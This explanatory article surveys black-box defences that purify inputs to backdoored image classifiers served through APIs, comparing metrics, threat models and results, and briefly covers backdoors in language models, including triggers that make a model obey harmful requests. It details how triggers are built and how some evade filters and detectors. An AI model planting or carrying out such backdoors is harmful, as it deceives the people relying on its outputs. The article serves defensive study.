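# Black-box purification against backdoors in models served through an API, and its limits

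## What a backdoor is and how a defence against it is scored

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only when an input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, but otherwise it performs about as well as a model without a backdoor. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as the types of road sign.

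Many people use a classifier without having a copy of it. They send pictures to a provider's server through an API (application programming interface) and get labels back, which is called machine learning as a service (MLaaS). These customers have black-box access, meaning they can see the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights, gradients or training data. They therefore cannot remove a backdoor from the provider's model. They can, however, use black-box purification, which alters each picture before it is sent so that a trigger stops working but the content needed for the right answer remains.

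Several such purifiers exist. In *Lite-BD*, which proposes a new one, Miah and Bi (2026) make four complaints about earlier purifiers: their designers do not justify their choice of image transformations, the methods depend on particular datasets, they use too much computing, and they neglect the frequency domain (a description of an image by how fast its brightness varies from place to place). Judging these complaints means reading many test scores, which requires a few definitions.

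### The two conditions

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns a label. Its developer sets the weights by training on a dataset of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the correct label for *x*. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning that dataset. The attacker adds a trigger Δ to some of the images, changes their labels to a target label *t*, and returns them to the dataset. Any input that carries the trigger, in training or in later use, is called a poisoned sample.

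Write *r*(*x*, Δ) for the image with the trigger merged into it. The trained model then meets two conditions, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, state in nearly this form:

- *f*(*x*) = *y* for a clean image *x* whose true label is *y*
- *f*(*r*(*x*, Δ)) = *t* for the same image with the trigger

A backdoored model can be almost as accurate as an unattacked one on clean images and still give the attacker's target label to nearly every triggered image. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its backdoored network labelled 94.54% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.88% for an unattacked network, and gave the target label to 99.91% of triggered images.

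A backdoored model gets past its buyer by behaving well on clean images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the attack, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it only if it reaches an agreed accuracy on images the customer has held back. Those images contain no triggers, so the check doesn't detect the backdoor. In the paper's street-sign experiments, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%, yet a sticker on a stop sign made the network classify the sign as a speed limit.

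Gu and colleagues also illustrate why this works with two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only detects the trigger and overrides the first when it is present. The attacker normally cannot add a second network, because the customer has fixed the architecture, but training on poisoned data finds weights that do both jobs inside one network.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a very small share of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 poisoned samples to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, and their attack produced the target label more than 90% of the time. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. So, as Li and colleagues point out, an honest company can train on data from untrusted third parties and serve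 a backdoored model without knowing it.

In the usual "all-to-one" setting, every triggered image goes to the same target label. In the "all-to-all" setting, the trigger moves each class to the next one on the list, so the target depends on the true label.

### The attacks that recur in tests

Researchers test purifiers against a fairly stable set of attacks, which differ mainly in what *r* does to the picture.

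BadNets, the original backdoor attack, overwrites a small patch of pixels with a fixed pattern. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) uses a patch of only 2 × 2 pixels on 32 × 32 images. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, lays a second picture faintly over the whole image. One version that *SemPurify* tests mixes in a Hello Kitty cartoon at a rate of 0.1.

SIG adds faint stripes to an image. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) define the brightness added at column *j* of an image *m* columns wide as *A* sin(2π*kj*/*m*), where *A* is the strength and *k* is the number of waves across the image. For traffic signs, they trained with *A* = 20 and *k* = 6, which makes the stripes almost invisible.

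*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as the trigger instead of an added pattern. It draws random shifts on a coarse grid, interpolates them smoothly over the whole picture and moves the pixels accordingly, with the same warp for every image. The early networks learned pixel-level artefacts of this process rather than the warp itself, so Nguyen and Tran added training images with other random warps and their true labels, which made only the one secret warp set off the backdoor. Human inspectors misjudged 28% of the images in the WaNet test, against at most 7.7% for four older attacks.

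BppAttack, by Wang and colleagues, reduces the number of colours in an image. By default it rounds each colour channel to 32 levels (5 bits), then dithers the result, spreading each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours to hide the banding. Inspectors misjudged 49.4% of these images, about the rate expected from random guessing.

In *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021), the attacker trains a generator network *g* together with the classifier instead of designing the trigger by hand. The attacker sets *r*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*) and caps how much any pixel may change. Since *g* takes the image as its input, each image gets its own nearly invisible noise.

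The LF ("low frequency") trigger was designed to avoid a weakness in older triggers. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found that patches, overlays and similar triggers leave strong high-frequency traces, which are abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels that are scarce in natural photographs. A detector trained to spot these traces caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. The LF trigger is a smooth pattern that avoids leaving such traces.

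In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons training images but leaves their labels correct. The alternative, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls "dirty-label", is to relabel the images, but anyone who looks through the data may then notice a frog marked "bird". SIG is a clean-label attack, in which Barni and colleagues put the stripes only on images that already belonged to the target class. They needed to poison many of these images. On handwritten digits, the attack weakened rapidly once fewer than a fifth of the target class carried the signal.

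Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that a network can classify a correctly labelled bird by its ordinary features, so it is unlikely to learn the trigger. They therefore distort the poisoned images just enough to make those features hard to use, though a person would still call each one a bird. The trigger is then easier for the network to learn than the features. Tables of results list this attack as "clean-label", CL or LC.

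### Repairing the model or cleaning the input

Authors use "purification" for two kinds of defence. Some mean repairing the model, for example by pruning neurons that clean images leave dormant or by retraining the network until the backdoor is gone. Others mean cleaning the input, which leaves the backdoor in the model but stops the image from triggering it. Doan and colleagues have clearer names for these, "model mitigation" and "input mitigation".

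Repairing a model means changing its weights, which requires access to them. Cleaning the training set before training, the main purpose of *DataElixir* (2023), requires access to that set. A customer behind an API has neither, so they can only work on the inputs. They could try to detect triggered images and discard them, but those images would then get no answer, which is why Yu and colleagues prefer to clean them. From here on, *purification* means cleaning inputs.

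The purifier receives an image that may or may not be *r*(*x*, Δ) and must turn it into some *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) = *y*. It need not recover *x* exactly. Unless the customer can reliably tell which images carry a trigger, the clean ones are purified too, and any damage to them is a drawback of the defence.

Many purifiers repair that damage with a diffusion model, a kind of network built to generate images. Developers train it by adding random noise to ordinary pictures in steps until only noise is left, and penalising the squared difference between the noise they added and the noise the network predicts. Reversing the process, by removing a little of the predicted noise at each step, turns pure noise into a plausible picture. The reverse process can also start from a partly noised image. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add a small amount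 of noise to a suspect image and then let the model rebuild a clean one. They were defending against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that has no backdoor. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model against backdoors in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*. Their method, ZIP, blurs the image (or applies a similar transformation) to destroy the trigger, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to restore the lost detail.

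### Three scores

Evaluations of purifiers report three percentages, all of them measured on the backdoored model after the purifier has processed the images:

- Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free images that the model labels correctly.
- Poisoned accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered images that get their true label.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that still get the target label.

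A good purifier has high CA, high PA and low ASR. Suppose a tester has 100 clean images and 100 triggered ones, and none of the triggered images truly belongs to the target class. The counts below are invented but typical of published results.

| | Clean, labelled correctly (CA) | Triggered, true label (PA) | Triggered, target label (ASR) | Triggered, some other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
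| No purifier | 94 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Heavy blur | 60 | 37 | 1 | 62 |
| Blur, then restoration | 87 | 83 | 2 | 15 |

Heavy blur cuts the ASR from 100% to 1%, but the model still misclassifies 63 of the 100 triggered images. One of these gets the attacker's target label, and the other 62 get some other wrong label because the blur destroyed detail the model needed or because remnants of the trigger still interfere. Judging the blur by ASR alone therefore overstates its benefit to a customer who wants to know what is in the picture.

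ShrinkPad, a simple purifier that shrinks the image and pads it back to size, is a published example. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.56% but a PA of only 36.85%. Some of this loss came from the shrinking and padding itself, since CA also fell, from 87.96% with no defence to 59.14%. Against the BadNets patch, ShrinkPad's CA and PA were almost equal, at 57.99% and 57.85%, so once the patch had stopped working, the model classified triggered images about as accurately as clean ones. Against Blended, PA was 22 points lower than CA, probably because the overlay covers the whole picture and still obscures it after it stops working as a trigger.

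Miah and Bi report a more extreme case. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, ShrinkPad reduced the ASR of the SIG attack to 0.0%, but the model had more or less stopped recognising traffic signs, with a PA of 3.8% and a CA of 8.6%.

CA can also mislead, because a purifier that hardly changes the image will score well on it. BDMAE looks for a suspicious region and repaints only that region. When Yu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against the faint cartoon overlay, which is not confined to one region, CA was high at 86.96%, but the ASR was 97.00%. PA is the hardest of the three to score well on by accident, because the trigger must fail and the content must survive. It still cannot replace CA, because most of the images an ordinary customer sends will presumably be clean.

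The worked example left out triggered images whose true class is already the target. Turner and colleagues build that exclusion into their definition of ASR, the probability that *f*(*r*(*x*, Δ)) = *t* given that *y* ≠ *t*. Without it, an image of a bird that the model correctly calls "bird" would count as a successful attack whenever "bird" is the target. Not every evaluation seems to exclude such images.

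PA and ASR can also be measured only by a tester who has triggered images. Researchers have these because they planted the backdoor themselves. A customer with some labelled images can measure CA on a live service, but can't measure PA or ASR without the trigger.

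## Working out what the user of an API can see and do

Whether a customer should clean their inputs depends on who might have planted a backdoor, who would put the trigger into an input, and what the API lets the customer do about it. Security researchers call a set of assumptions about these things a threat model. Designers of purifiers mostly agree about the attacker but differ more about what the customer can see and do, even though they all call the setting "black-box".

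### Who plants the backdoor and who sets it off

The model provider may be malicious. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. Snoogle builds in a backdoor, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which low-order digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank's model approves the loan.

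A malicious provider that serves the model from its own machines could also return any label it liked without a trigger, and cleaning the inputs would not stop that. A trigger is still useful to such a provider because the provider can sell it to others and the model passes ordinary accuracy tests in the meantime.

An honest provider can pick up a backdoor by training on poisoned data or, as Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) mention in *SampDetox*, by building on a pretrained model from an untrusted third party. Li and colleagues add that if people can ask a provider to make its model "unlearn" their data, an attacker can use innocent-looking requests to introduce a backdoor.

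Most designers of purifiers assume an attacker who controls all of training. Li and colleagues, for example, let the attacker poison the data, alter the training procedure or edit the weights afterwards. In *Beyond Small Patches*, which presents a purifier called TRIM, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) assume only that the attacker poisons part of the training data.

The trigger usually comes from someone other than the user. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that screens filings for fraud with a model bought from a company called Eve. A tax evader pays Eve, which tells him to write "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", and the filing passes. The authority submits the filing without knowing that it contains a trigger. In malware scanning, the attacker writes the file that the user checks. A user who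 submits only pictures they took themselves, of scenes that no attacker can reach, is at much less risk.

In the same example, Eve could instead build in a secret list of favoured people whose filings always pass. The taxpayer's identity is then the trigger, so nobody adds anything to the filing. A purifier could remove this trigger only by removing information that the model may need. Purification works only if the trigger is separate from the content.

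### How much access the user has

Authors commonly sort defences into white-box, grey-box and black-box, but they disagree about what grey-box means. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call a defender grey-box if they have some of the parameters, some validation data or a surrogate model. *STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, uses the term for access to a model's internals without its original training data. A customer with an API key and a folder of labelled photographs is grey-box by the first definition but not by the second. Asking what the defender can do is clearer than relying on these labels.

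A defender who holds the weights and some clean data can prune the model, retrain it or try trigger inversion, a search for a small change that makes the model give images of every class the same label. The search normally uses the model's gradients, so it needs the weights. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) points out that having the weights does not by itself provide representative examples of the trigger.

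*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes one form of partial access. The defender knows the network's architecture and can send their own inputs directly to its last layer and read the raw scores, but cannot see any weights. An ordinary image API accepts only pictures, so its customers could not send inputs directly to the last layer.

Some APIs return a score for every label, so a user can see the model's confidence fall before its answer changes. Others return only the predicted label. *SCALE-UP* (2023), which detects triggered images, needs only that label. It checks whether the label stays the same as the pixel values are multiplied, and it can run with no clean images or with a few from each class.

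The most restricted defender sends the model only the inputs they wanted classified anyway. Li and colleagues adopt this restriction because extra queries cost the user money and take computing time. A defence that meets this restriction is called query-free. Its drawback is that the defender never finds out whether the cleaning worked.

A change of label is only weak evidence that cleaning has broken a trigger. In Lite-BD, Miah and Bi compare the model's label before and after cleaning, and treat any change as a sign of a broken trigger. But cleaning can also change the label of a clean image by damaging it. Lite-BD returns the original image when no label changes, so most of the clean accuracy it loses presumably comes from these false alarms. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, average clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 73.4% with one of the two restoration models they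 tried. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy face the same ambiguity when they repaint one region of a picture at a time and watch for a change of label. They don't test large regions, since these are likely to be the main object or the background.

Researchers sometimes assume less access than the user has. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) treats people who download a language model from a public repository as black-box defenders, even though they have the weights on their own disk. Its reason is that they typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the model with the original weights.

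### What "black-box" means in six purifiers

The six purifiers below all count as black-box to their designers, but they differ in what they need besides the input itself.

| Purifier | Designers | Extra queries to the protected model | Clean task data | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | Shi and colleagues | None | None | Pretrained diffusion model |
| SampDetox | Yang and colleagues | None | None | Pretrained diffusion model |
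| BDFirewall | Li and colleagues | None, as a rule | Small proxy dataset resembling the task | Networks that locate, separate and repaint triggers; diffusion model |
| Lite-BD | Miah and Bi | Labels, to check the first stage and then to try out frequency filters | None | Pretrained super-resolution network |
| TRIM | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Labels, one for each candidate region not already in its cache | None | Segmentation network, feature encoder and, for large images, an inpainting model |
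| SemPurify | Yu and colleagues | None | None | Trusted image tagger; text-to-image model adapted for restoration |

Shi et al. and Yang et al. both allow the defender to query the model, but neither purifier uses this access. Yang et al. criticise earlier defences for repeatedly sending samples to the model.

Yu and colleagues argue that BDFirewall is impractical in a strict black-box setting because it needs clean images to set its detection thresholds. Their own method assumes a tagging network that no attacker has tampered with, which names the objects in a picture to guide the restoration model. Whether clean images or a suitable tagger is easier to get depends on the task. A hospital probably has plenty of clean scans, but a tagger trained on everyday photographs may not label them usefully.

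All six also rely on networks that somebody else trained, so a user who doesn't trust the API's model has to trust another supplier's. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the diffusion model's training data contained nothing about the triggers.

### Could the provider repair the model instead?

The usual argument for purification rules out the alternatives. Users can't repair the model, and detection only lets them stop using a backdoored model or discard a suspicious input. That leaves cleaning the input, which still produces an answer. Each of these claims is broadly true but overlooks something the user or the provider could do.

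The provider holds the weights, so it can repair the model itself. In *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), a defence for malware classifiers, the defender uses clean data to find neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, then fine-tunes the model while reversing the direction of the updates to those neurons. With 1% of the training data, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to almost zero. *PBP* describes its setting as MLaaS, but uses the term for a case where someone has bought or otherwise acquired a trained model and has a copy to work on.

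Plain fine-tuning on clean data is less reliable. Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, found that it often gets stuck at weights that still fit both the clean and the poisoned samples. Their method therefore pushes the weights away from their initial values.

An honest provider who suspects a problem should therefore try to repair the model. One successful repair protects every customer and adds nothing to the cost of each image. But customers can't make the provider repair the model or check that the repair worked.

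A malicious provider will not repair its own backdoor, and an outside auditor may not find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain simple kinds of model a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even given the weights and the training data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern neural networks, where undetectability is conjectured but not yet proved.

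Backdoors planted by poisoning data look easier to deal with. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* argues that, given labelled examples of the trigger at work, finding the trigger is computationally no harder than planting it. Defenders, however, have difficulty getting those examples.

### Could the user change supplier?

A user who learns that a model has a backdoor can switch to another provider. If a good alternative exists, switching is better than purification because it removes the backdoor from the user's work completely, without altering the images. Switching is a poor remedy if only one provider offers the service, or if the new provider built its model from the same poisoned data.

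The user also has to find out that the model has a backdoor, and some backdoors can't be detected by querying the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to add one to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The altered classifier checks the fine detail of its input for a valid signature and changes its answer if one is present. Without the key, no efficient search will find an input on which the altered and original classifiers give different answers. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different construction, and argues that black-box testing alone cannot give a worst-case guarantee.

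These are worst cases, and researchers test purifiers against much cruder attacks. But the worst cases mean that a user can't take a clean result from a model detector as proof that the model is safe.

Cleaning, however, does not depend on detection. Even a slight blur would presumably spoil a signature hidden in the last digits of the pixel values. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a cleaning defence that adds random noise to the input before classifying it. They find that it can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows a limit on how far the attacker alters an input. If instead the attacker knows the noise, they can prepare a trigger that withstands it. In the extreme case, noise strong enough to break the trigger would also make the model useless on clean inputs.

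Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none. They illustrate it with a program *P* that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n* and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, queries *P* for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses *P* to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with fresh values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to look for the inputs on which *P* fails.

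Some methods provably remove backdoors from machine-learning models using only queries, but the proofs require the true labels to follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs follow such a pattern. These methods also query the model at random points across the whole range of inputs, whereas adding noise tests the model only near the suspect input, where an attacker who controls the model can corrupt all its answers. Image purifiers seem to have the same weakness, because they too must return a picture close to the one they received.

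### When rejecting an input is the better choice

A rejected input gets no answer, which is a serious drawback for a car approaching a stop sign but matters less where a person can take over. The tax authority already sends suspicious filings to a human auditor, and a filing that seems to contain a trigger is an obvious one to send. In malware scanning, a trigger is itself good evidence that the file is malicious, so there is little reason to remove it and run the model again.

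A purified input can also get a wrong answer without warning. SemPurify had the highest average PA of the six purifiers that Yu and colleagues compared, but on German traffic signs the model still mislabeled about 14% of triggered images after purification. Where errors have serious consequences, a user may prefer no answer to a wrong one.

DataElixir, another defence in that comparison, tries to detect triggered images and purifies only those. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, this left clean accuracy unchanged at about 86%. But against the Blended attack, the ASR was 96.66%, because images that the detector missed went through without being purified.

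Users can combine the two approaches by sending the model both the original and the purified image, accepting the label if the two answers agree, and passing the input to a person if they don't. This requires an extra query for each image and will produce some false alarms.

Someone who keeps a log of past inputs could also search it for signs that a backdoor has been used. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) observes that activating the backdoor it studies means adding the same change to an input each time, so the change might show up as a repeated pattern across otherwise unrelated inputs. The paper leaves this idea for future work.

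### What cleaning costs on clean inputs

Most purifiers make the model less accurate on clean inputs, so purifying every input improves overall accuracy only if enough inputs carry a trigger. Suppose a share *p* of inputs carry a trigger, and purification lowers CA by *D* points and raises PA by *G* points. Overall accuracy then improves only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/(*D* + *G*).

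The table applies this formula to Yu and colleagues' results on German traffic signs, averaged over five attacks. With no defence, CA was 98.08% and PA was 5.90%.

| Purifier | CA after (%) | PA after (%) | Share of triggered inputs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 51.44 | 44.69 | 55% |
| BDMAE | 97.34 | 65.74 | 1.2% |
| ZIP | 81.30 | 75.29 | 19% |
| DataElixir | 94.83 | 34.34 | 10% |
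| SampDetox | 51.94 | 46.98 | 53% |
| SemPurify | 90.81 | 85.76 | 8% |

BDMAE improves overall accuracy at the lowest share of triggered inputs because it repaints only suspicious regions, but it left an average attack success rate of 26%. With SemPurify, about one input in twelve would have to carry a trigger before overall accuracy improved. Few users can expect that many, especially as they don't know whether their model has a backdoor.

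Purification is therefore justified only if triggered errors are much worse than ordinary ones. That is often reasonable to assume, since an attacker chooses when to use the trigger and what the model will then answer. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, SemPurify is worth using on these figures only if a triggered error is at least about 900 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

The figures vary a lot between papers. Miah and Bi also tested ZIP on German traffic signs, with a different classifier and different attacks, and average clean accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 92.9%. On their results, ZIP's break-even point is below 1% of inputs carrying a trigger, compared with 19% on Yu and colleagues' results. A user with some labelled images of their own should measure the loss of clean accuracy before deciding whether to use ZIP.

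### Language-model services

Many language models now accept images, so a user could run an image through a purifier before sending it to one. *BadToken* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack on models that take both images and text, tested ZIP on images sent to a backdoored version of LLaVA. (In one example, the backdoor made LLaVA describe two dogs as two cats.) ZIP weakened the attack somewhat, but the purified images could still contain enough of the trigger to set off the backdoor, particularly when the trigger was a patch.

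Text is harder to purify than images because changing one word of a request can change what the user is asking for, while a slightly blurred photograph usually still shows the same thing. The closest thing to purification for text is ONION, which removes suspicious words or word fragments before the input reaches the model. This can work when the trigger is a rare word that doesn't belong in the sentence. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that avoid this kind of filtering by using a particular sentence structure as the trigger, which leaves the text fluent. Other attacks use a topic or a named person as the trigger, or spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation. If the trigger is the subject of the user's question, a filter can't remove it without changing the question.

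Many input-side defences for text also need more access than an API gives. *SLIP* (2025), a defence for users of language-model APIs, lists ONION and several similar methods and says that most of them rely on white-box access.

BEAT, from *Probe before You Talk* (2025), does work through an API. It targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests when a prompt contains a trigger. The defender joins the user's prompt to a probe, a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, and sends both to the model. If the prompt contains a trigger, the model's response to the probe changes. BEAT needs an extra call to the model for each input and a separate text-embedding model to compare the responses. It detects triggered prompts but does not repair them, so the defender has to reject them. That may be acceptable for this kind of backdoor, since few honest users need an answer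 to a prompt that switches off a model's refusals.

*Lethe* (2025) notes that defences that work while the model is in use often do worse than repairing the model by fine-tuning. Chen, Sun and colleagues offer repair as a service, with a method called ProtoPurify. They train pairs of models from the same base, one on clean data and one with a known backdoor, and subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. They then average many such differences, or extract their main shared direction, to get a "prototype" of how backdoors change the weights. Finally, they find the parts of a suspect model's weights that align with the prototype and shrink them.

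On two open models with seven or eight billion parameters, ProtoPurify cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than three points. The defender can reuse the pool of differences for other models with the same architecture, and does not need to know the trigger or the task. But the method requires the weights of both the suspect model and the original base model. A company that has fine-tuned an open model can supply these, but its API customers can't, so they can only ask the company to have the model repaired.

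## Choosing a transformation that breaks the trigger

A user who can't see inside the model has to break a trigger without knowing what it looks like or where it is in the picture. Designers of purifiers therefore change the whole picture, and have to choose how. The first of Miah and Bi's four complaints is that earlier designers often didn't properly justify their choice.

### Why a small change can disable a trigger

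A backdoored network may not respond to a trigger that differs slightly from the one used in training. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square in the bottom-right corner as the trigger, then moved the square on the test images. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. They also kept the square in its original corner and changed its grey pixels, which had a brightness of 128 out of 255 in training. Darkening these pixels weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

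ShrinkPad moves the whole picture, so the user can move a trigger without finding it first. At its usual setting of four pixels, it shrinks a 32 × 32 image to 28 × 28 by bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest old ones. It then puts the smaller image at a random place in a 32 × 32 frame and fills the rest with zeros (black). In 24 of the 25 possible positions, a trigger from the corner is no longer in the corner, and in all 25 it is smaller and slightly blurred.

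ShrinkPad with four pixels cut the ASR to below 5% for all three attacks that Li, Zhai and colleagues tried, on both networks. With two pixels, the ASR was between 15% and 67%. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox of backdoor attacks and defences, describes the number of pixels as ShrinkPad's key setting and uses four in its example. Four pixels are an eighth of the width of a 32-pixel image but less than 2% of the width of a 256-pixel one, so larger images would probably need a larger number.

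Li, Zhai and colleagues also tried flipping the picture left to right. This lowered CA by less than one point and cut the ASR to about 1% for two attacks. It had no effect on the third, a label-consistent attack whose symmetrical trigger looks the same after a flip. All these results are for localised triggers. Even the attack they call Blended used a faint 3 × 3 square instead of an overlay on the whole picture.

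### What ShrinkPad costs in clean accuracy

Li, Zhai and colleagues found that ShrinkPad lowered CA by only 2.5 to 4.3 points, but others later measured much larger losses. The table shows results against BadNets patches on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Tested by | Network | CA before | CA after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhai and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 1.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 62.9 | 9.3 |
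| Yang and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 92.0 | 71.6 | 8.4 |
| Miah and Bi | ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 69.9 | 49.5 |

The difference may come from how the testers trained their networks. Li, Zhai and colleagues padded each training image by four pixels and cropped it back to size at a random position before adding the trigger. Their networks were therefore trained on many shifted images but never on a shifted trigger, which is ideal for ShrinkPad. If a trainer shifts the images after adding the trigger, the network is trained on the trigger in many positions and may learn to respond to all of them.

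Shi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One of their test attacks, PhysicalBA, comes from *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), the paper that Miah and Bi cite for ShrinkPad. The attacker applies random flips, shrinking and padding during training so that the trigger still works after such changes. Against this attack, ShrinkPad lowered CA by only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it slightly on German traffic signs, presumably because the network had been trained on shrunken, padded images. It also failed as a defence, leaving the ASR above 90% on both datasets.

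On traffic signs, estimates of CA after ShrinkPad vary even more. Miah and Bi measured an average of 8%, Yu and colleagues measured 51%, and Shi and colleagues measured about 77% for their patch and overlay attacks. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), which presents a defence called FIRE that works on a model's internal signals, also reports that ShrinkPad's PA varies substantially between attacks and datasets, though ShrinkPad sometimes matched FIRE against triggers that are very sensitive to resizing. Miah and Bi blame the padding for the loss of accuracy, which is plausible. Users can't tell from any of these papers how much accuracy their provider's model would lose with ShrinkPad, because they don't know how the provider trained it.

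### Shrinking the picture and enlarging it again

Miah and Bi looked for a better transformation by comparing ten of them, with an inverse operation where one exists. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG and BppAttack. For each attack, they measured ASR and CA on 100 random images and their triggered copies, before and after each of these operations:

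- shrinking to 50% and enlarging again, both by bilinear interpolation
- Gaussian blur over 5 × 5 pixels, then a sharpening filter
- Gaussian noise, then a conventional denoising filter
- JPEG compression at quality 50
- elastic deformation, which stretches the picture unevenly
- rotation by 15° and back
- cropping and "uncropping"
- a change of perspective
- median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood
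- random colour changes

Shrinking and enlarging reduced the ASR most on average. Blurring and sharpening came second.

Shrinking a picture to 50% replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average. If the trigger is a black-and-white checkerboard, every block inside it contains two black and two white pixels, so it becomes uniform grey, and enlarging the picture can't bring the pattern back. Averaging should also remove most of BppAttack's trigger, because its dithering keeps the average of neighbouring pixels close to the original colour.

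ShrinkPad and Lite-BD both shrink the picture, but ShrinkPad disrupts the trigger mainly by moving it, while Lite-BD returns everything to roughly its original position and relies on destroying fine detail. Lite-BD should therefore damage a solid patch several pixels wide less than a checkerboard, because averaging blocks of pixels inside the patch leaves their colour unchanged. Smooth patterns that cover the whole picture also keep most of their shape.

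In the finished defence, Lite-BD draws a scale factor *s* at random from a range between 0 and 1 and shrinks the image by multiplying its height and width by *s*, rounding down to whole pixels. A 32 × 32 image becomes 16 × 16 at *s* = 0.5, with a quarter of the original number of pixels, and 25 × 25 at *s* = 0.8, with 61%. A pretrained network then enlarges the shrunken image, whereas the preliminary study used simple interpolation.

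Miah and Bi tested different values of *s* on CIFAR-10. A small *s* lowers the ASR but also lowers PA, because shrinking destroys detail the model needs to recognise the object. A large *s* preserves the object but lets the trigger work more often. They recommend an intermediate value. The best value presumably depends on the size of the details that distinguish the classes and on the size of the trigger, which the user doesn't know.

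Drawing *s* at random makes it harder for an attacker to prepare a trigger for one exact size. However, the same picture can then get different labels when submitted twice, which may matter to a user who needs to reproduce a decision.

### Whether earlier designers justified their choices

Li, Zhai and colleagues, who designed ShrinkPad, justified moving the trigger. Besides testing its position, they compared ShrinkPad and flipping with changes that leave the trigger in place. They added Gaussian noise at four strengths and changed hue, contrast, brightness and saturation at four strengths each. None of the colour changes brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 92% for any attack. Noise did worse, because it ruined accuracy on clean images before it affected the trigger. With the strongest noise, clean accuracy against BadNets was 36.4% and the ASR was still 100%.

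They also looked at saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's answer. On triggered images these pixels were mainly in the trigger, but after ShrinkPad they were mainly on the object. This supports their explanation that a shifted trigger no longer attracts the network's attention. But they did not test blurring, so their results do not show that a defence has to move the trigger.

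Shi and colleagues chose blurring for ZIP because Zeng and colleagues had found strong high-frequency traces in most triggers, and averaging neighbouring pixels removes such traces. They tested the choice on 256 × 256 pixel images from Imagenette, which they either blurred by averaging over squares (kernels) 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide or converted to greyscale. They then restored each image with their diffusion model before classifying it. The figures are percentages, and CA is for the network with the BadNets backdoor.

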